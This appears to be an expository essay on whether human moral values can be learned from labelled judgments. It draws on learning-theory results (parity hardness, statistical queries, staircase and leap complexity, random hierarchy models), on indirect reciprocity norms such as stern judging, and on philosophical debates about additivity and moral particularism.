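However, a short list of combinations can't represent a long parity. If a DNF formula has 20 combinations and each involves at least six features, each combination is present in at most one situation in 64, so together they cover at most 31 per cent of situations. Always answering "no" is then right at least 69 per cent of the time. If some combination involves five features or fewer, there are at most 32 parities of those features, counting the constant. Blum and colleagues show that, with suitable signs, the label's correlations with these parities add up to 1, so at least one must be 1/32 or more in size. Only about 79 million parities involve at most five out of 100 features, so a computer can test them all.

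This means that any moral rule people could write as a few dozen combinations is at least weakly learnable with a feasible search, if the features are balanced and independent. Learning can be harder under other distributions. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning*, showed that if a learner must handle every distribution of inputs, the number of correlation queries or noisy gradient steps needed to learn DNF formulas grows exponentially in the cube root of n. This roughly matches the running time of the best algorithm they know of.

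A junta is a rule that depends on only k of the n features, so every parity of k features is a junta. In *Learning Juntas*, Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio (2003) call learning them the most important open question in learning from uniform inputs. Brute-force search takes roughly n^k steps, and their algorithm takes about n^(0.7k). It works because a rule on k features either correlates with a parity of fairly few of them or is a fairly simple polynomial in arithmetic modulo 2. In the polynomial case, the algorithm solves linear equations, which a statistical query (SQ) learner cannot do because it works only from averages. Mossel and colleagues note that juntas are provably hard for SQ learners.

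Many individual juntas are easy, though, such as the majority of k features. The type of label can also matter. In *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro consider a graded score computed from four hidden bits by multiplying each set of three and adding the four products. The score has no correlation with any single bit or pair of bits, so a learner that uses the squared loss needs on the order of n³ queries. But a score of −2 occurs only when exactly three of the four bits are +1, so among inputs with that score, each hidden bit averages ½ and every other bit averages zero. A learner that minimizes the absolute error can use this difference and needs only on the order of n queries. Changing the loss in this way doesn't help a reward model trained on yes-or-no judgments, because a two-valued label carries no such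 information beyond its correlations.

The difficulty also depends on the learner being unable to choose which situations it sees. A learner that can choose situations and ask for verdicts on them can change one feature at a time and see whether the verdict changes. For a parity of 20 out of 100 features, 101 verdicts are enough to find all the relevant features. Mossel and colleagues say that learning juntas with such questions is too easy to be interesting, and Blum and colleagues use them to weakly learn DNF formulas in polynomial time.

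### Exceptions that reverse the verdict

A DNF formula needs 524,288 combinations to express a parity of 20 features, and nobody would state a moral rule that way. But the same parity can be described briefly as a rule with 20 exceptions, each of which reverses the verdict regardless of which others apply. The table compares this rule with the ordered rule about promises.

| Serious harm | Agreed to bear it | Ordered exceptions | Reversing exceptions |
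|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | keep | keep |
| yes | no | break | break |
| no | yes | keep | break |
| yes | yes | keep | keep |

The two rules differ only when the person has agreed to bear any harm but there would be none. The agreement then makes no difference under the ordered rule, but turns "keep" into "break" under the reversing rule. That reversal makes little sense for promises, though philosophers have described cases in which one reason reverses the force of another. If all four rows are equally likely, the reversing rule has no correlation with either condition or with a constant.

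To write such a rule as a formula, let each exception be −1 if present and +1 if absent. The verdict is the default multiplied by all the exceptions, which is a parity. People could apply it easily by going through the features and switching their verdict at each exception. Reyzin describes a finite automaton that works this way, using 2n + 1 states to compute a parity over n features. The class of such automata has an SQ dimension that grows exponentially with n, so a rule can be easy to apply and still very hard to learn from averages.

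Real exceptions are usually rare, which helps the learner. An exception present 10 per cent of the time averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so with k independent exceptions the verdict's correlation with the default is 0.8^k. The last column shows how often the default is right when one particular exception is present.

| Reversing exceptions | Correlation with the default | Default is right | Default is right when a given exception is present |
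|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 90% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 76% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 55% | 43% |
| 20 | 0.01 | 50.6% | 49.3% |

As with parities of biased bits, a learner can find the exceptions by checking each feature in turn, because an irrelevant feature does not change how often the default is right. If each exception is present 10 per cent of the time, about 10,000 of 100,000 judgments contain it, and the sampling error is about half a percentage point. With ten exceptions, the default is right in 55 per cent of all cases but only 43 per cent of those containing a given exception, a difference the learner can easily detect. With twenty, the difference is only 1.3 points, which is hard to tell from chance when there are 100 features to check. But if each of the twenty is present only 1 per cent of the time, the default is right in 83 per cent of cases and the exceptions are easy to detect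 again.

Joshi and colleagues' results cover independent features of any frequency. By their criterion, learning a parity of k balanced features requires on the order of n^k queries, while learning k rare exceptions that each reverse the answer requires only on the order of n. The constant factor depends on k and on how rare the exceptions are.

### A simple default with a parity in the hard cases

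This reasoning depends on the exceptions being independent, but they may occur together in unusual situations. Suppose 98 per cent of situations are ordinary and the default is always right in them. In the other 2 per cent, each of 100 features is present half the time, and the verdict is the parity of 20 of them. The default is right in half of these cases, so its overall accuracy is 99 per cent.

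Removing the last 1 per cent of error is as hard as learning the parity. Even to reach 99.5 per cent accuracy, a learner must get 75 per cent of the hard cases right, which requires weakly learning a parity with 5.4 × 10^20 candidates. Averages over all situations reveal very little about the parity, because only 2 per cent of situations are hard cases. With a tolerance of 0.01, each query can test at most four candidates. If developers collected only hard cases, each query could test at most 10,000 candidates, and the learner would still face the original parity problem.

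A goal can therefore be easy to learn weakly and hard to learn fully, even when "weakly" means 99 per cent accuracy. How much the remaining 1 per cent matters depends on how much harm missed exceptions do. If the verdicts in the hard cases followed a decision list over single features, a learner that concentrated on those cases would find a correlation, then another in the cases that remained, and could continue until its error was as low as desired, so the rarity of the hard cases isn't the main obstacle.

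The ordinary SQ dimension is only 1 here, because any two candidate rules agree in 99 per cent of situations. Theorists have defined several measures of strong SQ dimension for such cases. Hans Simon gave the first for a fixed distribution of inputs, and Balázs Szörényi simplified it by counting functions whose correlations with each other are nearly equal, even if they are large. In the example, every pair has a correlation of exactly 0.98, so all 5.4 × 10^20 candidates count.

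Feldman's measure is closer to how training proceeds. Given a current guess ψ, it discards the candidates that ψ already predicts with an error of at most ε. It then subtracts ψ from each of the others and counts how many of the remainders are nearly uncorrelated with each other. The strong dimension is the largest count that any ψ can produce. In the example, let ψ be the default in ordinary situations and zero in hard cases. If ε is below 1 per cent, every candidate is left, and the remainders are uncorrelated parities. If ε is 1 per cent or more, every candidate is discarded and the count for this ψ is zero.

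Feldman proved that this dimension determines the number of queries needed to reach error ε, up to polynomial factors. A class is efficiently learnable exactly when, for every guess that isn't yet good enough, a small set of functions contains one that correlates noticeably with the difference between the target and the guess. The learner adds a multiple of that function to its guess and repeats. Each step reduces the squared distance between the guess and the target by at least 3τ², where τ is the tolerance. The squared distance starts at 1, so the learner needs at most 1/(3τ²) steps, or about 3,300 for a tolerance of 0.01.

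A goal can be hard to learn fully even if no feature reverses its effect. Feldman gives the example of monotone functions, where adding a feature never turns an acceptable situation into an unacceptable one. On uniform inputs, SQ learners can weakly learn this class in polynomial time, but any method needs exponentially many examples to learn it strongly.

Suppose there are 100 features that can each make a situation better. Situations with more than 50 of them are acceptable, and situations with fewer than 50 are not. About 8 per cent of situations have exactly 50. Adding features to one of these never produces another, so however they are labelled, the function stays monotone, meaning that adding a good feature never makes an acceptable situation unacceptable. A learner that counts features and gives all the situations with exactly 50 their more common label is at least 96 per cent accurate.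 But if those labels follow no pattern, the learner has to see the situations one by one, and there are about 10^29 of them. People could not remember that many separate verdicts either, so the part of their values that counting misses must come from some shorter rule.

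## Theory: when compositional and hierarchical structure makes a goal learnable

People usually judge a new situation within seconds or minutes, so whatever rule they follow must take a manageable number of steps. Tomaso Poggio of MIT and several co-authors argue that any function this easy to compute has a useful structure. They call a function of d inputs compositionally sparse if it can be computed in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in d, with each step using only a few inputs or earlier results.

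Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Position* that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse. They write out the computer's run as a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. Each entry depends only on a few neighbouring entries in the row above, so a run of 1,000 moments becomes at most about a million small steps.

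Deep networks can represent such functions efficiently. To approximate a function of d inputs to within an error ε, a network with a single hidden layer may need on the order of (1/ε)^d parameters, compared with d/ε² for a deep network whose connections follow the function's steps. For eight inputs and an error of 0.1, that is 100 million parameters versus 800, ignoring constant factors. So if people's values are efficiently computable, some deep network of reasonable size can represent them.

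But parities are efficiently computable too. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) uses the product of eight variables as an example of a compositionally sparse function. Computing it takes seven multiplications: four for neighbouring pairs, two for pairs of those results, and one for the last two. If the variables are +1 or −1, this product is the parity of eight bits.

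Danhofer and colleagues accept that compositional sparsity explains why a network can represent a function, but not why it can learn it. They argue from cryptography that if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, no polynomial-time method can learn every small circuit from examples. Parities lead to the same conclusion for noisy or large-batch gradient descent, without any unproved assumption.

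Poggio also asserts that compositional sparsity makes optimization efficient, because a learner can search through the possible structures step by step. This can't hold in general for learners that work from averages and see only inputs and final labels, because parities are compositionally sparse and such learners can't learn them efficiently. His theorem about learning assumes a dataset that records the result of every step of the computation.

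Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, showed that the number of examples needed to learn a compositional function depends mainly on how many inputs each step of the function has, and much less on the total number of inputs. Their bound applies to the network that fits the examples best among those with limited weights, so this result, too, leaves open whether gradient descent can find that network.

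### Steps that correlate with the label

Gradient descent also needs the intermediate results to correlate with the label. Suppose 81 balanced and independent features are divided into groups of three. The majority of each group is computed, then the 27 results are grouped and combined in the same way, and so on until one result remains, which is the label. This takes 40 steps with three inputs each. Each input to a majority has a correlation of ½ with its output, so each feature has a correlation of (½)⁴ = 1/16 with the label, which a learner can easily detect with 10,000 examples.

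The learner can also find out which features belong together. The product of three features from the same group has an absolute correlation of 1/16 with the verdict, compared with at most 1/64 for the product of three features from different groups. Once the learner has the 27 group votes, it faces the same problem with a third as many inputs and stronger correlations.

Replacing each majority vote with a parity of three bits leaves the wiring and the number of steps unchanged. The verdict becomes the parity of all 81 features, and every intermediate result before the last step has zero correlation with it. Both functions are compositionally sparse, but only the majority version gives a learner a signal to keep a correct intermediate result.

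### A staircase and a single parity during training

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of three hidden bits out of d:

x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The second is a staircase function. Its complex terms extend simpler terms that also correlate with the label, so a network can learn it in stages. Any method that only adjusts the weights on a fixed set of features needs on the order of d³ examples for either function. A two-layer network trained by gradient descent needs only on the order of d examples for the staircase, but that is not enough for x₁x₂x₃.

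The difference appears in the gradients. A neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the bits and applies a smooth function to it. At the start each weight has a size of about 1/√d, or 0.1 for d = 100. The gradient for the weight on x₁ then has three main parts:

- The label's correlation with x₁ alone contributes at full strength.
- Its correlation with a pair such as x₁x₂ contributes in proportion to the neuron's weight on x₂.
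- Its correlation with a triple such as x₁x₂x₃ contributes in proportion to the product of the weights on x₂ and x₃.

The table gives rough gradient sizes, omitting constants and signs and counting a weight as 1 once the network has learned it.

| Weight on | Staircase, at the start | Staircase, after learning x₁ | Staircase, after learning x₂ | x₁x₂x₃ alone, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | learned | learned | 0.01 |
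| x₂ | 0.1 | 1 | learned | 0.01 |
| x₃ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |

With the staircase, the weight on x₁ grows first because x₁ correlates with the label by itself. Once that weight has grown, the term x₁x₂ gives the weight on x₂ a larger gradient, so it grows next. The term x₁x₂x₃ then does the same for the weight on x₃. With x₁x₂x₃ alone, the gradient for each weight depends on the other two weights, which are still small, so all three have to grow together from a gradient of 0.01.

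With one new example per step, it takes about 10,000 steps to distinguish a gradient of 0.01 from sampling noise. Learning the staircase takes on the order of d steps, or 100 here before constant factors. It cannot take far fewer, because the noise in each example disturbs all d weights, so the steps have to be small.

The staircase above is a graded score, but a yes-or-no verdict can have the same form. The sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ is the majority of the three terms, which equals

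½(x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ − x₁x₃).

This verdict has a correlation of ½ with x₁, so a learner can again start there.

Abbe and colleagues define the merged-staircase property, which allows terms that don't form a single chain. It requires only that the terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one bit that no earlier term contains. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has this property, but x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ does not, because x₃x₄ adds two new bits. They prove that, in their setting and for a fixed number of relevant bits, the property is necessary for learning with on the order of d examples. It is also sufficient for almost all choices of the coefficients, though some symmetrical functions are exceptions.

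### Leap complexity

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended this to functions whose terms introduce more new bits at once. They write the function as a sum of parities and count the bits in each term that appear in no earlier term. The function's leap complexity, or leap, is the largest of these counts when the terms are ordered to make that largest count as small as possible. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ has a leap of 4, because the last term adds x₄, x₅, x₆ and x₇.

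They conjecture that training with a new example at each step takes about d^(leap − 1) steps, or about d steps when the leap is 1, up to logarithmic factors. The table gives the resulting estimates for three functions of ten hidden bits out of 100, ignoring constant factors.

| Function | Leap | Steps | Steps for d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂…x₁₀ | 10 | d⁹ | 10^18 |
| x₁…x₅ + x₁…x₁₀ | 5 | d⁴ | 10^8 |
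| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁…x₁₀ | 1 | d | 100 |

Adding one intermediate term cuts the training time by a factor of ten billion. The full staircase contains the same ten-bit parity as the first function, yet it takes no longer to learn than a function with a leap of 2.

Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for some functions of Gaussian inputs, using two-layer networks and a modified training procedure. For uniform bits, they also proved that any learner limited to correlation queries needs on the order of d^leap queries. In one experiment, a network with 300 neurons was trained in the ordinary way on 100 input bits. The target had terms of one, five, nine and fourteen bits, each containing all the bits of the one before. The network learned the terms in that order. Its error stayed nearly flat for a long time before each drop, and it stayed flat longest before the network learned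 the last term, which adds five bits.

Human values can meet this condition even if the considerations behind them interact in complicated ways. The leap is 1 as long as every relevant consideration makes some difference on its own, averaged over everything else. For example, if pain, consent and a promise each shift the average verdict a little, a network can identify all three before it learns that their combination has a special effect. Values would resemble parity only if several considerations made no difference on average, either alone or together with those the network has already learned.

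However, the theory assumes independent inputs and a small, fixed number of relevant bits. With many relevant bits, the simple terms may reveal which bits matter, but the network still has to compute a long parity of them. Abbe and colleagues note that this may be hard for ordinary networks even when the leap is 1. Each consideration must also make a large enough difference to measure, since the constant factors depend on the size of that difference.

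### The random hierarchy model

Staircases describe targets as sums of parities, which is an unnatural way to describe text or images. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, studied a model that is closer to a grammar. Each class label produces one of m short strings of high-level features. Each of those features produces one of m strings of lower-level features, and so on for L levels. The m alternatives are like synonyms, because exchanging one for another leaves the label unchanged. The rules are random, except that no string can come from two different features.

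The network sees only the lowest level and the label. In the experiments, deep networks needed about n·m^L examples, where n is the number of classes, m the number of synonyms per symbol and L the number of levels. Two-layer networks learned only after seeing a sizeable fraction of all possible inputs. If n = 8, m = 8 and L = 3, with eight symbols at each level and each symbol expanding into a string of two, the formula gives 4,096 examples out of about 16.8 million possible inputs.

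Deep networks begin to succeed when the training set is just large enough to reveal the correlations between short strings of low-level features and the label. These correlations exist because the rules are random, which usually makes a given string a little more common in some classes than in others. Synonyms have the same correlations with the label, so a network can learn to treat them as a single symbol. This shortens the input and makes the next level the lowest one. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this by swapping synonyms in the input and measuring how much the second layer's activity changed. The layer became insensitive to the swaps at the training set size at which the network learned the task.

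A parity can still occur in this model. With two symbols at each level and two synonyms per symbol, the rules divide the four possible pairs between two higher-level symbols. In two of the six ways to do this, the higher-level symbol is the parity of the pair. If this happens at any level above the lowest, the features below it have no correlation with the label. With many symbols, random rules are very unlikely to cancel these correlations exactly.

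Moral language has a similar structure in one respect, since people can describe the same betrayal in many ways. A network could learn to group these descriptions because they accompany the same verdicts. But this would fail if betrayal had no average effect on the verdict, and we can't tell from the random hierarchy model whether it does.

### Proofs for deep networks

In 2026 several papers proved formal versions of this picture. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved that a deep convolutional network, which applies the same weights to each short block of its input, can learn random hierarchy models from final labels alone. The network needs m^L examples, up to smaller factors. They train it one layer at a time, starting at the bottom. Each layer learns how likely each label is, given one block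 of features. Synonyms give the same label probabilities, so the next layer receives nearly the same input for all of them.

The proof suggests three conditions that together suffice for this kind of learning. The label must correlate with the lower-level parts, the lower layers must not fit the higher-level pattern by themselves, and later layers must be able to use the features the lower layers learn. Parities fail the first condition. The network's blocks also match the true grouping of the inputs from the start, which makes learning easier.

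A very long parity becomes learnable if the target also contains its parts. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) considers a score that adds products of two bits, products of four, products of eight and so on, up to the product of all d bits. A learner can find the pairs first, multiply them to get candidates for the products of four, keep those that correlate with the score, and repeat. With 1,024 bits it needs only ten rounds. In the paper's example, each of the right pairs has a correlation of about 0.014 with the score, so roughly a million examples are enough to identify them.

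They prove that a network with about log₂ d layers can learn all such functions efficiently, and that networks with a fixed number of layers, smooth neurons and limited weights cannot even approximate this score well when d is large. The training procedure adjusts one layer at a time by a special method, so the learning result doesn't cover ordinary gradient descent on the whole network.

Training one layer at a time can also miss some features. *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (2026) describes "deep staircases", in which the first features are detectable from the start but the next ones become accessible only through a signal from later layers back to earlier ones. In its experiments, a method that sends this signal back does considerably better than layer-by-layer training. A feature without a detectable correlation at the start may therefore gain one later, as the rest of the network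 improves.

Another way to provide a signal is to label the intermediate steps. In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, Daniely (2026) considers examples that each come with many labels, from simple to complex, where every complex label is a simple function of simpler ones. He proves that a residual network, in which each layer adds to the previous layer's output, can learn all the labels efficiently without being told which ones are simple. This covers even functions that require many steps in sequence, and it makes a parity learnable if the examples include its partial products as labels.

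Daniely argues that human teachers provide such labels naturally. He models the brain as a circuit, and each extra label as a majority vote over randomly chosen parts of it. With enough of these labels the final verdict becomes learnable, although it might be intractable to learn from verdicts alone. In moral cases people do say more than "wrong", such as that someone lied, broke a promise or humiliated a friend. But the theorem requires every example to have all its labels, and Daniely acknowledges that real examples usually have only one.

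### A moral rule that contains a long parity

Research on indirect reciprocity provides a moral rule for which the intermediate steps make all the difference. It studies why people help others who will never repay them. One explanation is that helping earns a good name, and people with a good name receive help from others. A social norm determines which acts earn a good name. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, simulated competition between groups with different norms, and the norm they call stern judging came out ahead:

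| Recipient's name | Donor's act | Donor's new name |
|---|---|---|
| good | helps | good |
| good | refuses | bad |
| bad | helps | bad |
| bad | refuses | good |

If +1 stands for "good" and "helps" and −1 for "bad" and "refuses", the donor's new name is the product of the act and the recipient's name. But the recipient got that name in the same way, by helping or refusing someone else. If each donor is the recipient in the next encounter, the name after 20 encounters is

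name₂₀ = act₂₀ × act₁₉ × … × act₁ × name₀.

A reputation is therefore a parity over a whole chain of acts. If acts were like coin flips, a learner predicting names from a record of 100 acts, 20 of which formed the chain, would face 5.4 × 10^20 candidates. This is the same number as for any parity of 20 out of 100 bits. If the learner also sees the recipient's current name, however, the rule has only two inputs. Even if the learner must find those two among 100 features, it has only 4,950 pairs to test, and a leap of 2 adds little to the training time.

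Errors make the difference larger. If each judgment is wrong 5 per cent of the time, it multiplies the correlation between the true product and the recorded name by 0.9, which leaves 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, after 20 encounters. Someone who knew the entire chain of acts and applied the norm perfectly would match the recorded name only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for someone who knew the recipient's recorded name.

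People don't act at random, though. If donors follow the norm 90 per cent of the time and judges make no errors, 90 per cent of people have a good name. The simple rule "helpers are good" then has a correlation of 0.8 with the right verdict and is correct in 90 per cent of cases. It is wrong whenever the recipient has a bad name, so a learner that stops there has not learned how stern judging differs from approving of all help. The learner can easily remove the remaining error if the data show whether the recipient has a good or bad name.

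So far, everyone has shared one opinion of each person. If observers judge privately, stern judging turns their disagreements about a recipient into disagreements about the donor, because observers who see the same act each multiply it by their own opinion of the recipient. If two observers' opinions of the recipient have correlation q, and each observer errs independently 5 per cent of the time, their opinions of the donor have correlation 0.9 × 0.9 × q = 0.81q. After ten such steps, an initial correlation of 1 falls to 0.12, and it keeps falling towards zero. Under the simpler norm that helping is always good, the correlation would stay at 0.81, because the observers' earlier opinions would not affect their judgements.

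*Effect of Assessment Error and Private Information on Stern-Judging in Indirect Reciprocity* (Uchida and Sasaki, 2013) found that even a slight error rate eventually leaves only half of a stern-judging population with a good reputation. *Indirect Reciprocity with Private, Noisy, and Incomplete Information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) simulated the "leading eight", a group of norms, including stern judging, that sustain cooperation when reputations are public. With private opinions and errors of perception, most of the eight were no longer stable. Even where one of them evolved, cooperation could fall considerably if errors were common.

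A simple norm seems to be enough to sustain cooperation when reputations are public. *Social Norm Complexity and Past Reputations in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Santos, Santos and Pacheco, 2018) also covers norms that depend on people's past reputations. Stern judging, which ignores past reputations, combined more than 90 per cent cooperation with the least complexity. This is some evidence that norms can work well in a society without long chains of conditions, if people share a record of the intermediate results, in this case reputations.

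That record also matters for a learner. If labellers have unrelated private opinions of a recipient, half will approve of helping that person and half will disapprove. Their average verdict then contains no signal, unless the data also include each labeller's opinion of the recipient.

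## Philosophical and evolutionary arguments about whether values form a learnable pattern

A four-row table can specify a norm like stern judging. Moral philosophers disagree about whether anyone could write out morality as a whole, and some doubt that even pain or a promise always counts in the same direction, for or against an act. Few of them had learning theory in mind, so most connections between their claims and parity functions are inferences.

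### Factors that change each other's weight

Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ in nothing else. In 1975 James Rachels described two men who each set out to drown a young cousin. Smith drowns his cousin, while Jones finds his already drowning and lets him die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Rachels expects us to agree that Smith behaves no worse than Jones. He concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, and that other factors must explain why typical killings are worse.

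Shelly Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected that this inference relies on the unstated assumption that if a factor matters at all, it makes a difference in every pair of cases where it alone varies. That in turn assumes that the moral status of an act is the sum of separate contributions from each factor.

Suppose instead that killing normally counts twice as heavily as letting die, but that neither counts against someone who acts in self-defence. The weight against an act could then be

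h × r × s,

where h is the harm, r is 2 for killing and 1 for letting die, and s is 0 in self-defence and 1 otherwise. A pair of cases involving self-defence would show no difference between killing and letting die, although the difference is large everywhere else.

Kagan suggested making room for such cases either by giving up the idea that contributions add up or by letting some factors change the weight or direction of others. *Exploring Alternatives to the Simple Model* (2011) examines both. A learner that sees only situations and verdicts can't tell the two approaches apart, because they can produce the same verdicts.

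An interaction of this kind still gives gradient descent a strong signal. If 5 per cent of cases involve self-defence, killing still adds 0.95h to the average weight against an act. More generally, if the features are balanced and independent, and a factor always pushes the verdict in the same direction when it matters, its correlation with a yes-or-no verdict equals the share of situations in which changing that factor alone would change the verdict. This share can be small. If an act is acceptable only when ten conditions all hold, each condition has a correlation of 1/512, and a learner needs several hundred thousand examples to detect it.

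Factors that make some situations better and others worse can be harder to learn. On a view that philosophers associate with Kant, happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. In the simplest version, the verdict is the product of two features with values +1 and −1, which is a parity of two bits. Happiness has no correlation with the verdict if half of all people are virtuous, but a correlation of 0.6 if 80 per cent are.

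The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz denies that such cases are counterexamples to additivity. He argues that a virtuous person's happiness is good because the person has what they deserve, and a vicious person's happiness is worse because that person does not. "Having what one deserves" is then a single feature that always counts in the same direction. Schwarz regards additivity as a constraint on how to describe value systematically rather than a substantive claim about value.

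An additive description of value always exists, because any function of n binary features is a weighted sum of their parities, but it may need as many as 2^n terms. For a learner, whether value is additive matters less than whether the features that make it additive are few and already available. A network that has learned the concept of moral desert from text needs only one query to find the Kantian pattern.

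In *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, Keeling writes the additive view as a weighted sum of factors with values +1 and −1, and notes that machine learning researchers know its limits well. In one of his examples, a bomb that would destroy all life has a switch in London and another in Chicago, and it explodes only if they are in opposite positions. Two villains, unaware of each other, each plan to flip one switch. We ought to panic if exactly one of them gets past the guards. No weights w₁ and w₂ can produce this verdict, because the sum would have to be negative both when the two villains succeed (w₁ + w₂ < 0) and when they both fail (−w₁ − w₂ < 0), which is impossible.

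This is again a parity of two bits, but Keeling adds that both switches are heavily guarded. If each villain succeeds 10 per cent of the time, independently of the other, panic is right in 90 per cent of the cases where the London villain succeeds and in 10 per cent of the cases where the London villain fails. A learner would quickly find that correlation. Keeling thinks defenders of additivity can explain such cases away, since the basic reason to panic is that the bomb will explode.

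Keeling's main objection concerns simpler rules. Sometimes one ought to act if at least one of two factors is present, and sometimes only if both are. If a present factor counts as +1 and an absent one as −1, the weighted sum when exactly one is present is either w₁ − w₂ or w₂ − w₁, and these can't both be positive or both be negative. If a total of zero is enough for acting, the model can represent "at least one" but not "both", and if zero is not enough, the reverse is true. Keeling argues that no plausible modification avoids the dilemma. The objection may have force against a theory of reasons, but it doesn't prevent learning, because a learner can add a constant to the sum. x₁ + x₂ + 1 is positive if at least one factor is present, and x₁ + x₂ − 1 is positive only if both are. With balanced factors, each has a correlation of ½ with the verdict under either rule.

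### Reasons that switch sides

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, holds that moral thought does not depend on principles. The core of his view is the holism of reasons, the claim that a feature that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he begins with an example about belief. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I have taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue.

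Dancy thinks that reasons for action work the same way. An act's being illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but can be a reason to do it if the act is a protest against a law that interferes in private life. Wiping a sweating person's brow is considerate, but Dancy doubts that this gives us any reason to wipe a torturer's.

The drug example is another parity of two bits in which one bit is nearly constant. If people have taken the drug in 1 per cent of cases, an object's apparent colour correlates at 0.98 with its real colour. Reversals hide a feature from a learner completely only if they are as common and as important as the cases in which the feature counts in its usual direction.

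Many of Dancy's examples involve no reversal. For example, a promise made under duress may give no reason to keep it. Dancy calls the absence of duress an enabling condition. It is not itself a reason to keep the promise, but the promise gives a reason only when it holds. An enabling condition multiplies a reason's weight by 1 when it holds and by 0 when it doesn't, whereas a reversal multiplies the weight by −1. Multiplying by 0 some of the time reduces a feature's average effect but cannot cancel it.

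Holism also requires very little variation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that holism is a claim about what is possible, so it allows a consideration to count in the same direction with the same force in every actual case, as long as it might count differently in some other case. Holism therefore implies nothing about the correlations in real data. In a parity function, by contrast, every feature reverses its effect in exactly half of all contexts.

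Opponents of holism often reply that the examples describe the reasons incompletely. Cullity and Holton (2002), in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, discuss enjoyment, which usually counts in favour of an act but seems to count against it when the enjoyment is sadistic. An opponent can say the real reason was always non-sadistic enjoyment. But there are other bad kinds, such as enjoying the sight of harm without malice, so the list of exclusions grows. Perhaps only an evaluative word, such as "innocuous", covers them all. A learner would have to find many such exclusions unless it already had a feature for "innocuous".

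Cullity and Holton also separate two claims that particularists usually make together. The first is that a reason for an act in one case can be a reason against it in another. The second is that no finite set of exceptionless principles, stated in descriptive terms, determines the right verdict. Neither claim implies the other. Roger Crisp and Joseph Raz deny the first but accept the second. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith are prepared to accept the first but insist that there are such principles.

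A parity function fits the view of Jackson, Pettit and Smith, because each of its features can count for or against depending on the others, yet its rule can be written in one line. Morality could therefore be holistic and still follow a rule, but showing that a rule exists would not show that a learner could find it from averages. Kant may offer another example of holism with a rule. On one reading reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person's happiness counts in favour of an act when it is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise does not count at all.

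Selim Berker argues that particularists who reject principles altogether leave it unclear what it means for a reason to "count in favour" of something, because they have to deny that any finite formula turns the reasons in a situation into an overall verdict. Parity functions raise a similar puzzle even though they do have a formula, because none of their features counts in favour of anything on average. People often say that pain counts against an act and that a promise counts in favour of keeping it, which would be odd if these features made no average difference to their verdicts.

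This is only weak evidence, because such statements may not be about averages. Dancy suggests that pain is bad by default, meaning that its badness needs no further explanation, but a case where pain is not bad does. Such a default could have many exceptions.

### Whether right acts have anything in common

Some particularists go further and hold that morality is "shapeless". Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* defines an evaluative term as shapeless if the things it applies to, actual and possible, share no real similarity that someone could specify in independently intelligible, non-evaluative terms. If "wrong" is shapeless, no description in terms of harm, deception, consent or similar features picks out all and only the wrong acts.

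Shapelessness is a much stronger claim than that morality is complicated. Väyrynen points out that a pattern too complex for human language or thought would still be a shape. He found no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. John McDowell, whom philosophers usually credit with the idea, argued only that it is possible. Väyrynen adds that terms like "pain" and "belief" may also be shapeless in relation to non-psychological descriptions, so shapelessness would not be unique to values.

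The positive cases of a parity of natural features all have an even number of the listed features, so the parity is not shapeless. It resembles a shapeless concept only in that a learner may find no simple feature that the positive cases share. But a shapeless concept can still correlate strongly with simple features. For example, causing pain could have a correlation of 0.8 with wrongness even if no formula covers every wrong act.

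| Claim | Example | Correlation with single features |
|---|---|---|
| A factor's weight depends on other factors | Killing and letting die count equally in self-defence | Remains if the factor ever matters |
| A factor can switch sides | A red appearance after taking the drug | Remains unless the reversals cancel out |
| Right acts have no natural shape | No description covers all and only wrong acts | May be strong, weak or absent |
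| The verdict is a parity of several balanced, independent features | An even number of hidden features is set | None |

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that two acts cannot differ morally without differing in some natural respect. So in principle there is a list of every possible situation with its moral verdict. Both sides agree that this list would not count as a moral principle, and nobody could learn it one entry at a time.

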